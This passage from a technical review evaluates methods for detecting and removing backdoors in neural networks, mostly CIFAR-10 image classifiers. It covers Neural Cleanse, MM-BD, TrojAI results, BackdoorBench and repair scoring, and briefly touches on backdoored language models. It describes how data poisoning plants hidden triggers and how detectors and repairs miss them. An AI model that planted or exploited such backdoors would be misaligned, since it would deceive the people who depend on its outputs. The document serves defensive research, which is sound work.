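| BTI-DBF, threshold 10% | 84% / 60% | 86% / 52% | 100% / 84% | 74% / 74% | 24% | 60% | 46% |
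| BTI-DBF, threshold 100% | 42% / 30% | 60% / 44% | 66% / 36% | 44% / 10% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| MM-BD | 66% / 40% | 32% / 0% | 68% / 20% | 52% / 12% | 0% | 10% | 0% |
| MM-BD with CSO | 96% / 70% | 78% / 66% | 100% / 94% | 84% / 78% | 20% | 48% | 36% |
| MLBD with CSO | 88% / 46% | 78% / 46% | 100% / 46% | 78% / 72% | 18% | 48% | 30% |

Neural Cleanse found 94% of the one-to-one BadNets backdoors even though it searches for a trigger that works on images from every other class. When the mixed-label attack cut the patches' side effects by more than half, the detection rate fell to 48%, which suggests that the detector had been relying on them.

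Yang and colleagues are also promoting a rival method, MM-BD with CSO. They ran the older detectors on their default settings but tested five penalty weights and five network layers for MM-BD with CSO. With the chosen weight of 400, the test results exactly match the main tables for clean models and for both kinds of one-to-one BadNets, so the same models were probably used for tuning and scoring. A weight of 100 gave a detection rate of 70% on one-to-one BadNets, barely above plain MM-BD's 66%. The rate stayed at 90% or more for weights from 200 upwards, so the advantage doesn't depend on one exact value.

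They also tested harder cases. One attack trains the model to make the internal features of triggered and clean images indistinguishable. Plain MM-BD found none of these backdoors, and the CSO version found 40%. For ordinary BadNets attacks on a vision transformer, plain MM-BD found 42% and the CSO version found 78%.

### How much the poisoning rate explains

Most of these detection rates are far below those in the papers that introduced the detectors. According to Yang and colleagues, UNICORN's published rate for BadNets was 95% with 5% of the data poisoned, compared with 54% here with 0.1% poisoned. BTI-DBF's rate fell from 100% to 72%. Yang and colleagues attribute the drop to the lower poisoning rate.

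They partly test this explanation in their appendix by raising the poisoning rate to 10% for four all-to-one attacks and rerunning MM-BD, with and without CSO.

| Attack | Original rate | MM-BD, original rate | MM-BD, 10% | With CSO, original rate | With CSO, 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WaNet | 5% | 90% | 98% | 88% | 96% |
| Input-aware | 5% | 76% | 88% | 84% | 96% |
| Label-consistent | 5% | 30% | 78% | 76% | 100% |
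| Bpp | 1% | 0% | 66% | 36% | 88% |

Detection improved in all eight comparisons. For WaNet and the input-aware attack, the gain was 8 to 12 points, or about one model in ten, which could easily be noise. For plain MM-BD, the gains on the other two attacks were 48 and 66 points, too large to dismiss as noise. However, at a 10% poisoning rate, the label-consistent attack poisons the whole target class, and a drop in clean accuracy could reveal it without any detector.

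The poisoning rate clearly matters for MM-BD. But the controls don't include UNICORN, BTI-DBF, Neural Cleanse or BadNets, so they provide no direct evidence about the two drops they are supposed to explain.

The main results suggest that low poisoning rates don't fully explain the missed backdoors. At the same 0.1% rate, UNICORN found 80% of the one-to-one BadNets backdoors but only 54% of the all-to-one ones. It also scored below 95% on every all-to-one attack that used a 5% rate, with scores from 34% to 76%. At that 5% rate, BTI-DBF's scores ranged from 4% to 100% depending on the attack.

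The published and new figures also come from different trained models, and perhaps from different rules for counting a detection. The low threshold that Yang and colleagues added to BTI-DBF is very unlikely to explain the difference, since almost any model exceeds it. A small experiment on CIFAR-10 would settle the question by training BadNets models at a 5% poisoning rate with the same network and settings, then rerunning both detectors.

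### What ten models can show

If a detector finds the backdoor in nine of ten models, the exact 95% confidence interval for its true detection rate runs from about 55% to 99.7%. At the lower end, nine or more successes would happen only 2.5% of the time, and at the upper end, nine or fewer would happen only 2.5% of the time. Ten successes out of ten are compatible with a true rate as low as 69%, and none out of ten with a rate as high as 31%.

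Running each detector five times doesn't turn ten models into fifty. If one treats 45 successes in 50 trials as independent, the interval shrinks to between 78% and 97%, but five runs on one model share its weights, its trigger and its target class. Let ρ be the correlation between the outcomes of two runs on the same model. The trials are then worth about

50 / (1 + 4ρ)

independent ones. This is 50 if the runs are unrelated, 17 if ρ is 0.5, and 10 if every run on a model gives the same answer.

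Repeated seeds do measure how stable the detector is. A score of 90% could mean that the detector always finds nine backdoors and never finds the tenth. It could also mean that it misses five of the ten backdoors in one run out of five, in which case a user could find all ten by taking a majority vote over several runs. A table that lists only the percentage can't distinguish these cases.

Comparing two detectors on the same ten models is somewhat easier, because only the models on which they disagree matter. If the detectors were equally good, each would be equally likely to win any disagreement. Five disagreements would all go the same way 6% of the time by chance, and six would 3% of the time, so a detector that never loses has to win on at least six models to reach the usual 5% significance level. If it loses on one, it has to win on at least eight. The gap on WaNet between 26% for Neural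 Cleanse and 90% for MM-BD is roughly that size. The gap on BadNets between 90% for Neural Cleanse and 92% for MM-BD with CSO is meaningless. Yang and colleagues highlight any relative improvement of at least 20%, which includes CSO raising Neural Cleanse from 82% to 100% on the blended patch, a difference of less than two models.

Other experiments are only slightly larger. *Lie Detector* (2025) uses 20 clean and 20 backdoored ResNet-18 models per attack and reports both detection and false-alarm rates. If a detector found 18 of the 20 backdoored models, the 95% confidence interval for its detection rate would still run from 68% to 99%.

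Measuring the false-alarm rate takes the most models, because a useful detector should produce few false alarms. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 5%, an experimenter needs to test 59 clean models and have the detector flag none of them. At five minutes per training run, 59 ResNet-18 models take about five hours to train on one GPU. Neural Cleanse would take about five more hours to inspect them at the speed measured in the original MM-BD tests. With so little computing time required, there is little reason to test only ten clean models in a CIFAR-10 paper.

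### Clean models from more than one recipe

Adding clean models helps less if they are all alike. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) gives an example from language models. Its detector produced no false alarms on clean models that shared one training recipe, but when the experimenters trained clean models at a quarter of the usual learning rate, two scored 5% and 6% above the threshold. Rescaling each model's weight changes to a common size reduced false alarms from two in six to none.

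The CIFAR-10 comparison has a similar gap. Yang and colleagues used ResNet-18 for some attacks and PreActResNet-18 for WaNet, Bpp and the input-aware attack, but report a single set of ten clean models. That set can't include ten clean models of each architecture, so part of the difference between clean and backdoored scores could come from the architecture.

False-alarm rates also change with the dataset. In the same paper, Neural Cleanse flagged 28% of clean models on CIFAR-10, 38% on German traffic signs and 90% on TinyImageNet, a 40-class set of small photographs. PT-RED flagged no clean models on TinyImageNet. Neural Cleanse still identified the correct class out of 40 in every BadNets trial on TinyImageNet, so its search evidently worked there but its threshold failed. An ROC curve would have shown whether a stricter threshold could reduce the false alarms without missing backdoored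 models.

*LoRA as Oracle* (2026) counts false alarms on a more varied set of 48 clean models, with three random seeds and four architectures for each dataset. Its detector flagged 12 of them, or 25%, with an interval from about 14% to 40%. When the method "repaired" these 12 healthy models, they lost an average of 2.7 points of clean accuracy, and at most 4.7. A 25% false-alarm rate may be tolerable if flagged models are repaired with so little loss of accuracy, but not if they are discarded.

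### Hidden test sets in TrojAI

In most CIFAR-10 papers, the people who propose a detector also train the models they test it on. The TrojAI programme separated these roles. IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence community, ran the programme with the standards institute NIST. Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) describe its methods and results in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*. The programme's evaluators trained 19,264 models, ranging from image classifiers to large language models, and about half of them were backdoored.

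Most rounds used separate training, test and holdout sets of models. Teams received the training models with their labels and submitted finished detectors as sealed software packages. NIST ran these without an internet connection on test models that the teams never saw. Because a team could submit about twice a day and adjust its detector to the results, NIST used the holdout set to check for overfitting to the test models.

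A TrojAI detector outputs a probability that the model has a backdoor and needn't name the target class. The main score was originally cross-entropy, which gives a penalty of −ln(1 − p) when a detector assigns probability p to a clean model. The penalty is 2.3 at p = 0.9, 4.6 at p = 0.99 and infinite at p = 1. Teams learned to clip their probabilities to avoid the heaviest penalties. The programme eventually made the AUC its main score, to measure how well a detector separates clean models from backdoored ones rather than how well a team calibrates its probabilities.

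These are the AUCs that three teams achieved on image classification by reconstructing triggers, with cross-entropy in brackets.

| Round | Test models | Purdue | SRI | Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2020 | 100 | 0.91 (0.30) | | |
| August 2020 | 144 | 0.91 (0.34) | 0.88 (0.47) | 0.71 (6.19) |
| December 2020 | 288 | 0.92 (0.32) | 0.91 (0.37) | 0.65 (1.54) |
| February 2021 | 288 | 0.90 (0.32) | 0.93 (0.34) | 0.61 (1.35) |
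| September 2022 | 216 | | 0.86 (0.48) | |

A detector that gives every model a 0.5 probability of being backdoored has a cross-entropy of 0.69. Indiana's detector in August 2020 had a far worse cross-entropy, but its AUC was still above 0.5, so the two scores can lead to opposite conclusions about whether a detector is useful. With 288 test models, half of them backdoored, an AUC of 0.92 has a standard error of about 0.017. This is small enough to distinguish Indiana from the other two teams, but not to distinguish Purdue from SRI.

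An AUC of 0.92 isn't comparable with Neural Cleanse's 90% on BadNets. TrojAI teams could fit their detectors to roughly 1,000 labelled models in the early rounds, which an ordinary user can't do. Reese and colleagues found signs of overfitting to these training models, although scores on the test and holdout sets were similar. They also tested detectors from three image rounds on models from the other rounds. Several detectors did well in their own round but poorly in the others, though Purdue's later submissions transferred better than its early ones.

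The number of classes seems to matter too. In the September 2022 round, detectors correctly classified 76% of models with fewer than 15 classes and 87% of models with more. CIFAR-10 models, which have 10 classes, would fall in the harder group. But the evidence is mixed, since the two best teams in February 2021 showed opposite patterns.

The TrojAI data are also inconclusive about poisoning rates. For the February 2021 round, Reese and colleagues write in their results that backdoors became harder to detect as more of the data carried the trigger, but their conclusion for the round lists lower trigger fractions among the hard cases. They separately tested detectors on language models with backdoors that had low attack success rates. On question-answering models, the median detector lost less than 0.05 of AUC. On larger language models, four detectors had perfect AUCs against strong backdoors,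 but the worst of the four fell to about chance against 12 weak ones.

A smaller contest, the Rayan AI Contest, also used hidden models, including some trained on CIFAR-10. *No Trust Issues Here* (2025), the runner-up's report, gives accuracies of 79% for the winner and 78% for the runner-up. The rules allowed one minute of computing per model, while Neural Cleanse took about five minutes per CIFAR-10 model in the MM-BD timings. Accuracy also combines missed backdoors and false alarms into one figure. If half the models were clean, a detector could score 79% by finding every backdoor but flagging 42% of clean models, or by finding 58% of backdoors with no false alarms.

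False alarms remained a problem throughout TrojAI. Clean networks can learn shortcuts, such as associating cows with grass, that an attacker could exploit much like a planted trigger. A detector that flags a clean model may therefore have found a pattern that controls the model's output, but this still counts as a false alarm because nobody planted the pattern. To limit these errors, the evaluators tried to make their models accurate and resistant to adversarial examples, and teams added filters to discard false triggers. Reese and colleagues still list distinguishing natural weaknesses from planted backdoors as an open problem.

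## Comparing removal methods with a shared benchmark

A user who finds a backdoor can discard the model, but may have no substitute and no access to the original training data. Removal methods are meant to make such a model usable again. Experimenters judge them by the remaining attack success rate and the loss of clean accuracy.

### Neural Cleanse's own repairs

Wang and colleagues proposed two repairs, pruning and unlearning, both of which use the trigger that Neural Cleanse reconstructs. For pruning, they run clean and triggered images through the model and rank the neurons in the second-to-last layer by how much more strongly each responds to the triggered images. They then set neurons to zero, starting with the highest-ranked, until the reconstructed trigger stops working. On traffic signs, pruning 30% of the neurons cut the attack success rate to nearly 0% and lowered clean accuracy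 by 5 percentage points. The top 1% of neurons were enough to activate the backdoor, but lower-ranked neurons could still activate it after those were pruned.

The results of pruning depend on which layer is pruned. On YouTube Face, pruning the second-to-last layer, which has only 160 neurons, lowered clean accuracy from 97.6% to 81.4%. Pruning the last convolutional layer instead brought attack success below 1% on all four BadNets models and reduced accuracy by less than 0.8 points. Pruning also works only if the reconstructed trigger activates the same neurons as the attacker's. On the Trojan square model, pruning 30% of the neurons reduced the reconstructed trigger's success to 10.1%, but the attacker's own square still worked on 87.3% of images.

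For unlearning, Neural Cleanse fine-tunes the whole model for one epoch, a single pass over the data. It takes a 10% sample of the clean training images (all of them for the small PubFig set), adds the reconstructed trigger to a fifth of the sample and keeps the correct labels. The control is fine-tuning on a similar sample without triggers. Each table cell gives clean accuracy, then attack success with the attacker's trigger.

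| Model | Before repair | Unlearning with the reconstructed trigger | Fine-tuning on clean images only |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 98.5% / 99.9% | 97.7% / 0.6% | 97.4% / 93.4% |
| GTSRB | 96.5% / 97.4% | 92.9% / 0.1% | 92.0% / 95.7% |
| YouTube Face | 97.5% / 97.2% | 97.9% / 6.7% | 97.8% / 95.1% |
| PubFig | 95.7% / 97.0% | 97.4% / 6.1% | 97.7% / 93.3% |
| Trojan square | 70.8% / 99.9% | 79.2% / 3.7% | 79.5% / 10.9% |
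| Trojan watermark | 71.4% / 97.6% | 78.8% / 0.0% | 79.5% / 0.0% |

Fine-tuning on clean data largely removed both Trojan backdoors, but the attack success rate stayed above 93% on every BadNets model. Wang and colleagues suggest this is because the Trojan attack depends on a few precisely tuned neurons, which ordinary training soon disturbs, while BadNets changes all the layers.

On traffic signs, unlearning lowered accuracy by 3.6 points, but the control, clean fine-tuning, lowered it by 4.5 points and left the backdoor in place. The loss therefore probably comes from retraining on a small sample rather than from removing the backdoor. Both Trojan models gained about 8 points of accuracy whether or not the sample contained the trigger.

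### Fine-pruning, ANP and I-BAU

Other removal methods don't search for a trigger. Fine-pruning (2018) relies on clean and triggered images activating different neurons. It prunes neurons that stay inactive on clean images, then fine-tunes the model on clean images to recover accuracy.

ANP, introduced in *Adversarial Neuron Pruning Purifies Backdoored Deep Models* (2021), looks for neurons that are unusually sensitive to changes in their weights. It perturbs the weights to cause as many errors as possible, learns a mask value for each neuron over 2,000 steps, and prunes the neurons whose values fall below a threshold. The original tests used ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and included the BadNets, Blended and SIG attacks.

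I-BAU searches for a change to clean images that makes the model misclassify them, trains the model to classify the changed images correctly, then repeats both steps. A planted trigger is one such change, so this training should weaken the backdoor even if the search never finds the attacker's exact pattern.

### What BackdoorBench fixes

Wang and colleagues did not repair any models trained on CIFAR-10, so comparisons on that dataset rely on later experiments. BackdoorBench is the largest shared source. In the 2022 version, Wu and colleagues ran eight attacks against nine defences, and with no defence, at five poisoning rates (0.1%, 0.5%, 1%, 5% and 10%). They repeated this on five networks and four datasets (CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, German traffic signs and Tiny ImageNet), which gave 8,000 results.

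The 2024 extension covers 12 attacks, 16 defences and four networks in its main evaluation. A full grid with the same five rates and four datasets would have 15,360 attack-defence pairs, but Wu and colleagues report 11,492, so about a quarter of the combinations are missing. Some gaps are unavoidable because ANP needs batch-normalisation layers, which not every network has. The journal version, published in August 2025, gives the same total. BackdoorBench has a public leaderboard for the individual results.

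The benchmark gives most removal methods 5% of the training data as clean images, or 2,500 on CIFAR-10. It also keeps each method's settings constant across attacks and poisoning rates. Wu and colleagues say in their supplement that they used the settings recommended by the original papers where these existed, and otherwise chose values that reproduced published results in one case and kept them for the rest. Fixed settings put a method that needs retuning for each attack at a disadvantage, but they argue that a real defender has no rule for retuning either.

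BackdoorBench's main results for Neural Cleanse report attack success rate and clean accuracy after repair, not how often it detects a backdoor. If the detection step misses the backdoor, the model is left unchanged and the attack success rate stays the same. A high attack success rate can therefore mean either that detection missed the backdoor or that the repair failed. Clean accuracy helps distinguish the two cases, because an unchanged model has exactly the same accuracy as it does with no defence.

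The benchmark's repair step also differs from the original Neural Cleanse method. The supplement describes it as pruning, but the listed settings include an "unlearning ratio" of 0.2, and the main paper groups Neural Cleanse with the fine-tuning methods. The benchmark's general setting for defences on CIFAR-10 is 100 epochs, whereas Wang and colleagues used one.

TrojanZoo (2022) is the closest alternative to BackdoorBench. According to Wu and colleagues, it implements eight attacks and 14 defences. It covers trigger size and transparency, whether backdoors carry over to downstream tasks, and the trade-off between detecting a backdoor accurately and recovering its trigger. BackdoorBench focuses on poisoning rates, network architecture and how networks learn poisoned images. TrojanZoo is therefore more relevant to how well Neural Cleanse detects backdoors, while BackdoorBench is more relevant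 to how well it repairs networks.

### How much of BadNets and Blended survives

The CIFAR-10 results below come from several experiments. *TARE* ran the BackdoorBench pipeline with 10% of the data poisoned, and a separate set-up with 5% poisoned. *Towards Backdoor Stealthiness in Model Parameter Space* (2025) used ResNet-18. *Unlearning Backdoor Attacks through Gradient-Based Model Pruning* (2024) used PreActResNet-18 and averaged five runs in each of several settings, so its results are shown as ranges.

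The table also includes NAD and CLP. NAD fine-tunes a copy of the model on clean images, then trains the original to match the copy's internal attention patterns. CLP needs no images and prunes the channels whose weights can most amplify a change in their input.

| Defence | Experiment | BadNets success left | Blended success left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | *TARE*, BackdoorBench pipeline | 1.5% | |
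| Fine-tuning | *TARE*, separate set-up | 37% | |
| NAD | *TARE*, BackdoorBench pipeline | 1.4% | |
| NAD | *TARE*, separate set-up | 48% | |
| Fine-pruning | *Towards Backdoor Stealthiness in Model Parameter Space* | 71.7% | 99.99% |
| Fine-pruning | *Unlearning Backdoor Attacks through Gradient-Based Model Pruning* | 0.4% to 0.9% | 13% to 15% |
| ANP | *Towards Backdoor Stealthiness in Model Parameter Space* | 1.1% | 0.3% |
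| ANP | *Unlearning Backdoor Attacks through Gradient-Based Model Pruning* | 0.02% to 2.4% | 3.6% to 47% |
| CLP | *Towards Backdoor Stealthiness in Model Parameter Space* | 49.0% | 0.5% |

Fine-pruning either removes BadNets almost completely or leaves most of it, depending on who runs it. Lost accuracy doesn't explain the difference, since the repaired model in one of the successful settings still had 91.5% clean accuracy, compared with 92.4% where fine-pruning failed. Results can also vary widely within one setting. ANP's 47% on Blended is a mean of five runs with a standard deviation of 24 points.

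Results for clean fine-tuning disagree even more. It left attack success above 93% on the 2019 BadNets models but at 1.5% in BackdoorBench's pipeline. The length of training may explain part of the gap, since BackdoorBench fine-tunes for 100 epochs. It can't explain all of it, because *TARE* used the benchmark's fine-tuning settings in a separate set-up and still found 37%. Fine-tuning cleared the backdoor in one of eight runs there, compared with all 11 in the benchmark's pipeline. The two set-ups also differ in network and poisoning rate.

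Wu and colleagues conclude that most defences remove BadNets easily but have difficulty removing Blended. The fine-pruning results are consistent with this, but CLP did far better on Blended than on BadNets, so a method that removes either trigger may fail on the other.

Neural Cleanse's repair results on CIFAR-10 in BackdoorBench depended on whether its detection step succeeded in that run, so no single figure describes them. Its search is poorly suited to blended triggers. In *Stealthy Backdoor Attack via Confidence-driven Sampling* (2023), Neural Cleanse lowered a blended attack's success on ResNet-18 from 82.7% to only 78.1%, while fine-pruning lowered it to 67.2%. Repeated runs varied by about 2.5 points, so the Neural Cleanse result is little better than no repair. The attack was also weaker before repair than those in the table, so these figures aren't directly comparable with the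 table's.

### When more poisoning makes removal easier

A higher poisoning rate usually strengthens an undefended attack, but Wu and colleagues found that it can also make the backdoor easier to remove. On CIFAR-10, the attack's success rate after fine-tuning, fine-pruning, NAD or Neural Cleanse tended to rise with the poisoning rate and then fall sharply. The pattern held when they repeated the experiments with five random seeds. Methods that filter the training set, such as Activation Clustering, showed no such fall, probably because they miss more poisoned images when the set contains more of them.

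They illustrate the fall with the label-consistent attack at poisoning rates of 5% and 10%. Before the repair, the model poisoned at 5% had 99% accuracy on the clean images set aside for fine-tuning, while the model poisoned at 10% had 92%. They suggest that the more heavily poisoned model fits clean images less well, so fine-tuning on them changes its weights more and disrupts the backdoor.

A simpler explanation fits the same numbers: at 10%, the attack leaves no unaltered airplanes in the training set. Suppose the model's accuracy on the other nine classes stays at 99%. An overall accuracy of 92% then implies that it recognises only 29% of clean airplanes:

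0.9 × 99% + 0.1 × 29% = 92%

The fine-tuning set has about 250 clean airplanes, and the model would misclassify most of them. Fine-tuning would teach it to recognise airplanes without the trigger, which could weaken its reliance on the trigger. This is an inference. A run at a 9% poisoning rate would test it, because that rate leaves 500 airplanes untouched.

The same problem affects the other cases that Wu and colleagues examine in detail. Of the 500 training images that ABL set aside for unlearning, none were poisoned when the label-consistent attack used a 5% poisoning ratio, and all were at 10%. ANP pruned 328 neurons after a 5% SIG attack and 466 after a 10% one. Both attacks are clean-label, so at 10% they leave no unmodified images in the target class.

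A dirty-label attack such as BadNets leaves plenty of clean images in every class at a 10% poisoning rate, so a lack of clean airplane images can't explain a fall at that rate. Wu and colleagues' explanation may well hold for dirty-label attacks, but their detailed evidence comes from attacks for which 10% is a special case.

### Combining success and accuracy in one score

BackdoorBench also combines the two outcomes in a defence effectiveness rate (DER), which Wu and colleagues took from the paper that introduced FT-SAM:

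DER = (max(0, drop in attack success) − max(0, drop in clean accuracy) + 1) / 2

Both drops are fractions, so 90 percentage points count as 0.90. These invented cases show how the score behaves.

| Attack success | Clean accuracy | DER |
|---|---|---|
| 95% to 5% | Falls by 2 points | 0.94 |
| 95% to 45% | Unchanged | 0.75 |
| 30% to 0% | Unchanged | 0.65 |
| 95% to 0% | 93% to 10% | 0.56 |
| Unchanged | Unchanged | 0.50 |

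The highest possible score is (1 + s)/2, where s is the attack's success rate before the repair. A perfect repair of a weak attack with s = 0.3 scores 0.65, less than a repair that removes about half of a strong attack. Averages over different attacks therefore partly reflect how strong those attacks were. A ruined model that gives every image the same wrong label also scores higher than an unrepaired model.

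DER doesn't measure how the model classifies triggered images that no longer reach the target class. In one setting of *Unlearning Backdoor Attacks through Gradient-Based Model Pruning*, fine-pruning cut Blended's success rate to 14%, but the model assigned only 53% of triggered images to their true class and the remaining third to other wrong classes. Wu and colleagues therefore added a robust improvement rate, which replaces the drop in attack success with the rise in robust accuracy. If the attack had started at 100% and clean accuracy hadn't changed, this repair would have a DER of 0.93 and a robust improvement rate of 0.77.

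Other experimenters set a maximum attack success rate that a repaired model must meet, which is below 20% for Qi and colleagues and at most 5% in *TARE*. Unlearning on YouTube Face and PubFig, which left rates of 6.7% and 6.1%, meets only the 20% limit, as does fine-pruning on Blended, which left 13% to 15%. The 5% limit makes sense only if the test set excludes the target class, since a perfectly repaired CIFAR-10 model would otherwise show an attack success rate of about 10%.

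A pass mark avoids DER's problem with weak attacks, as long as the attack was strong before the repair. For some of its comparisons, *TARE* requires an attack success rate of at least 90% before the repair.

### What the repair would cost a clean model

The 2019 results on traffic signs suggested that the clean accuracy lost during a repair does not come from removing the backdoor. *TARE* tests this systematically by training a "twin" with the same recipe and random seed as the backdoored model but at most ten poisoned images, too few to plant a working backdoor. The twin then goes through the same repair.

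On BackdoorBench's BadNets models, fine-tuning lowered the backdoored model's accuracy by 2.1 points and its backdoor-free twin's by only 0.1. I-BAU lowered the twin's accuracy by 5.7 points, more than the drop reported for the backdoored model, so most of I-BAU's damage would probably have happened without a backdoor. Forcing Neural Cleanse to repair a never-poisoned model lowered its accuracy by 3.4 points, which a user would lose after a false alarm.

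Results also depend on how the starting model was trained. BackdoorBench normally lowers the learning rate gradually over 100 epochs, which helps a network converge. For WaNet, Bpp and the input-aware attack, it schedules the first reduction at epoch 100, when training ends, so these models never train at a lower rate. Fine-tuning then completes their training and raises clean accuracy, so removing the backdoor seems to improve the model's accuracy.

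*TARE* swapped the two training schedules. On WaNet's twins, fine-tuning, fine-pruning and NAD raised accuracy by an average of 1.8 points under the original schedule but lowered it by 0.8 under the gradual one. On BadNets' twins, switching from the gradual schedule to WaNet's turned a loss of 0.5 points into a gain of 2.1. Wu and colleagues had disclosed these schedules in 2022, and a user who received a model trained on WaNet's original schedule would benefit from fine-tuning it. But because the schedule determined whether accuracy rose or fell, the gain isn't evidence that a defence removes WaNet without reducing accuracy.

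DER does not reflect these gains because it counts any rise in accuracy as zero. This has little effect on the score, since a 2-point gain would add only 0.01. Comparing accuracy losses between attacks is a more serious mistake, and *TARE* found two defence papers, out of 48 it examined, whose claims of no accuracy loss depended on such a comparison.

The audit also found that BackdoorBench's pipeline chooses ANP's pruning threshold by measuring attack success on the test images. This requires access to the trigger that a defender is trying to remove. Wu and colleagues had described a fixed threshold of 0.2 in 2022. With a rule that doesn't use attack success, the drop in the twin's accuracy after ANP rose from 2.5 to 6.4 points. ANP's benchmark results are therefore closer to its best possible performance than to what a user should expect.

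The accuracy loss also depends on the supply of clean images. Fine-pruning lowered the twin's accuracy by 3.8 points with 1% of the training data and by 0.3 points with all of it, so a reported loss means little unless the paper states how many clean images the method used.

### Other triggers after the known one stops working

All these scores are for the attacker's original trigger. In Wang and colleagues' experiment on the Trojan square, pruning nearly disabled one pattern but left another working. On their traffic-sign model with nine planted squares, one round of detection and unlearning addressed only one square, but three rounds brought the attack success rate for all nine below 5%.

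Abad, Franch and colleagues (2026), in *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor*, argue that even a model with a single planted trigger has many others. They average the model's internal features over clean images and over triggered ones, and take the difference as a "backdoor direction" d. For each test image, they then search for a small change that maximises

log p_t(x′) + β·(φ(x′)·d)

where p_t is the probability of the target class, φ gives the features and β sets how strongly the search follows the direction. By default, no colour value may change by more than 8 of the 255 levels.

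Backdoored CIFAR-10 models were repaired with NAD and with BAN, a 2024 method that fine-tunes the model while perturbing its neurons. The first figure is the success rate of the original trigger after repair, and the second is the success rate of the new search.

| Attack | After NAD | After BAN |
|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 8.9% / 63.4% | 11.7% / 80.9% |
| Blended | 7.9% / 79.1% | 9.4% / 87.5% |
| WaNet | 10.4% / 68.1% | 8.6% / 82.0% |
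| Input-aware | 10.4% / 85.0% | 21.1% / 74.2% |

The original triggers had almost certainly stopped working in most of these models. Abad and colleagues report that clean models also score about 10% on CIFAR-10 and 1% on CIFAR-100, as expected if their test set includes images from the target class.

It is much less clear that the backdoor survived. The search makes a different change for each image, so the results are closer to adversarial examples than to a trigger that works on arbitrary images. Ordinary CIFAR-10 networks are also easy to fool with changes of this size. Abad and colleagues checked that the original triggers don't work on clean models, but they don't report running the new search on a model that never had a backdoor.

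Their other tests don't show that the repaired models still rely on the backdoor direction either. Before any repair, a standard adversarial search that ignored this direction succeeded on 98% of images for BadNets and 97% for Blended. Moving a BadNets model's features along the direction raised the target class's probability from about 7% to nearly 100%, which is good evidence that the direction matters before repair.

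It would also help to run the same search on a twin model that was never poisoned but had been through NAD or BAN. If the search succeeded equally often on the twin, the results would reflect ordinary adversarial weakness. A much lower success rate on the twin would support the claim that part of the backdoor remains. Finding one fixed pattern that works on many images would be even stronger evidence, but Abad and colleagues leave the search for one to future work.
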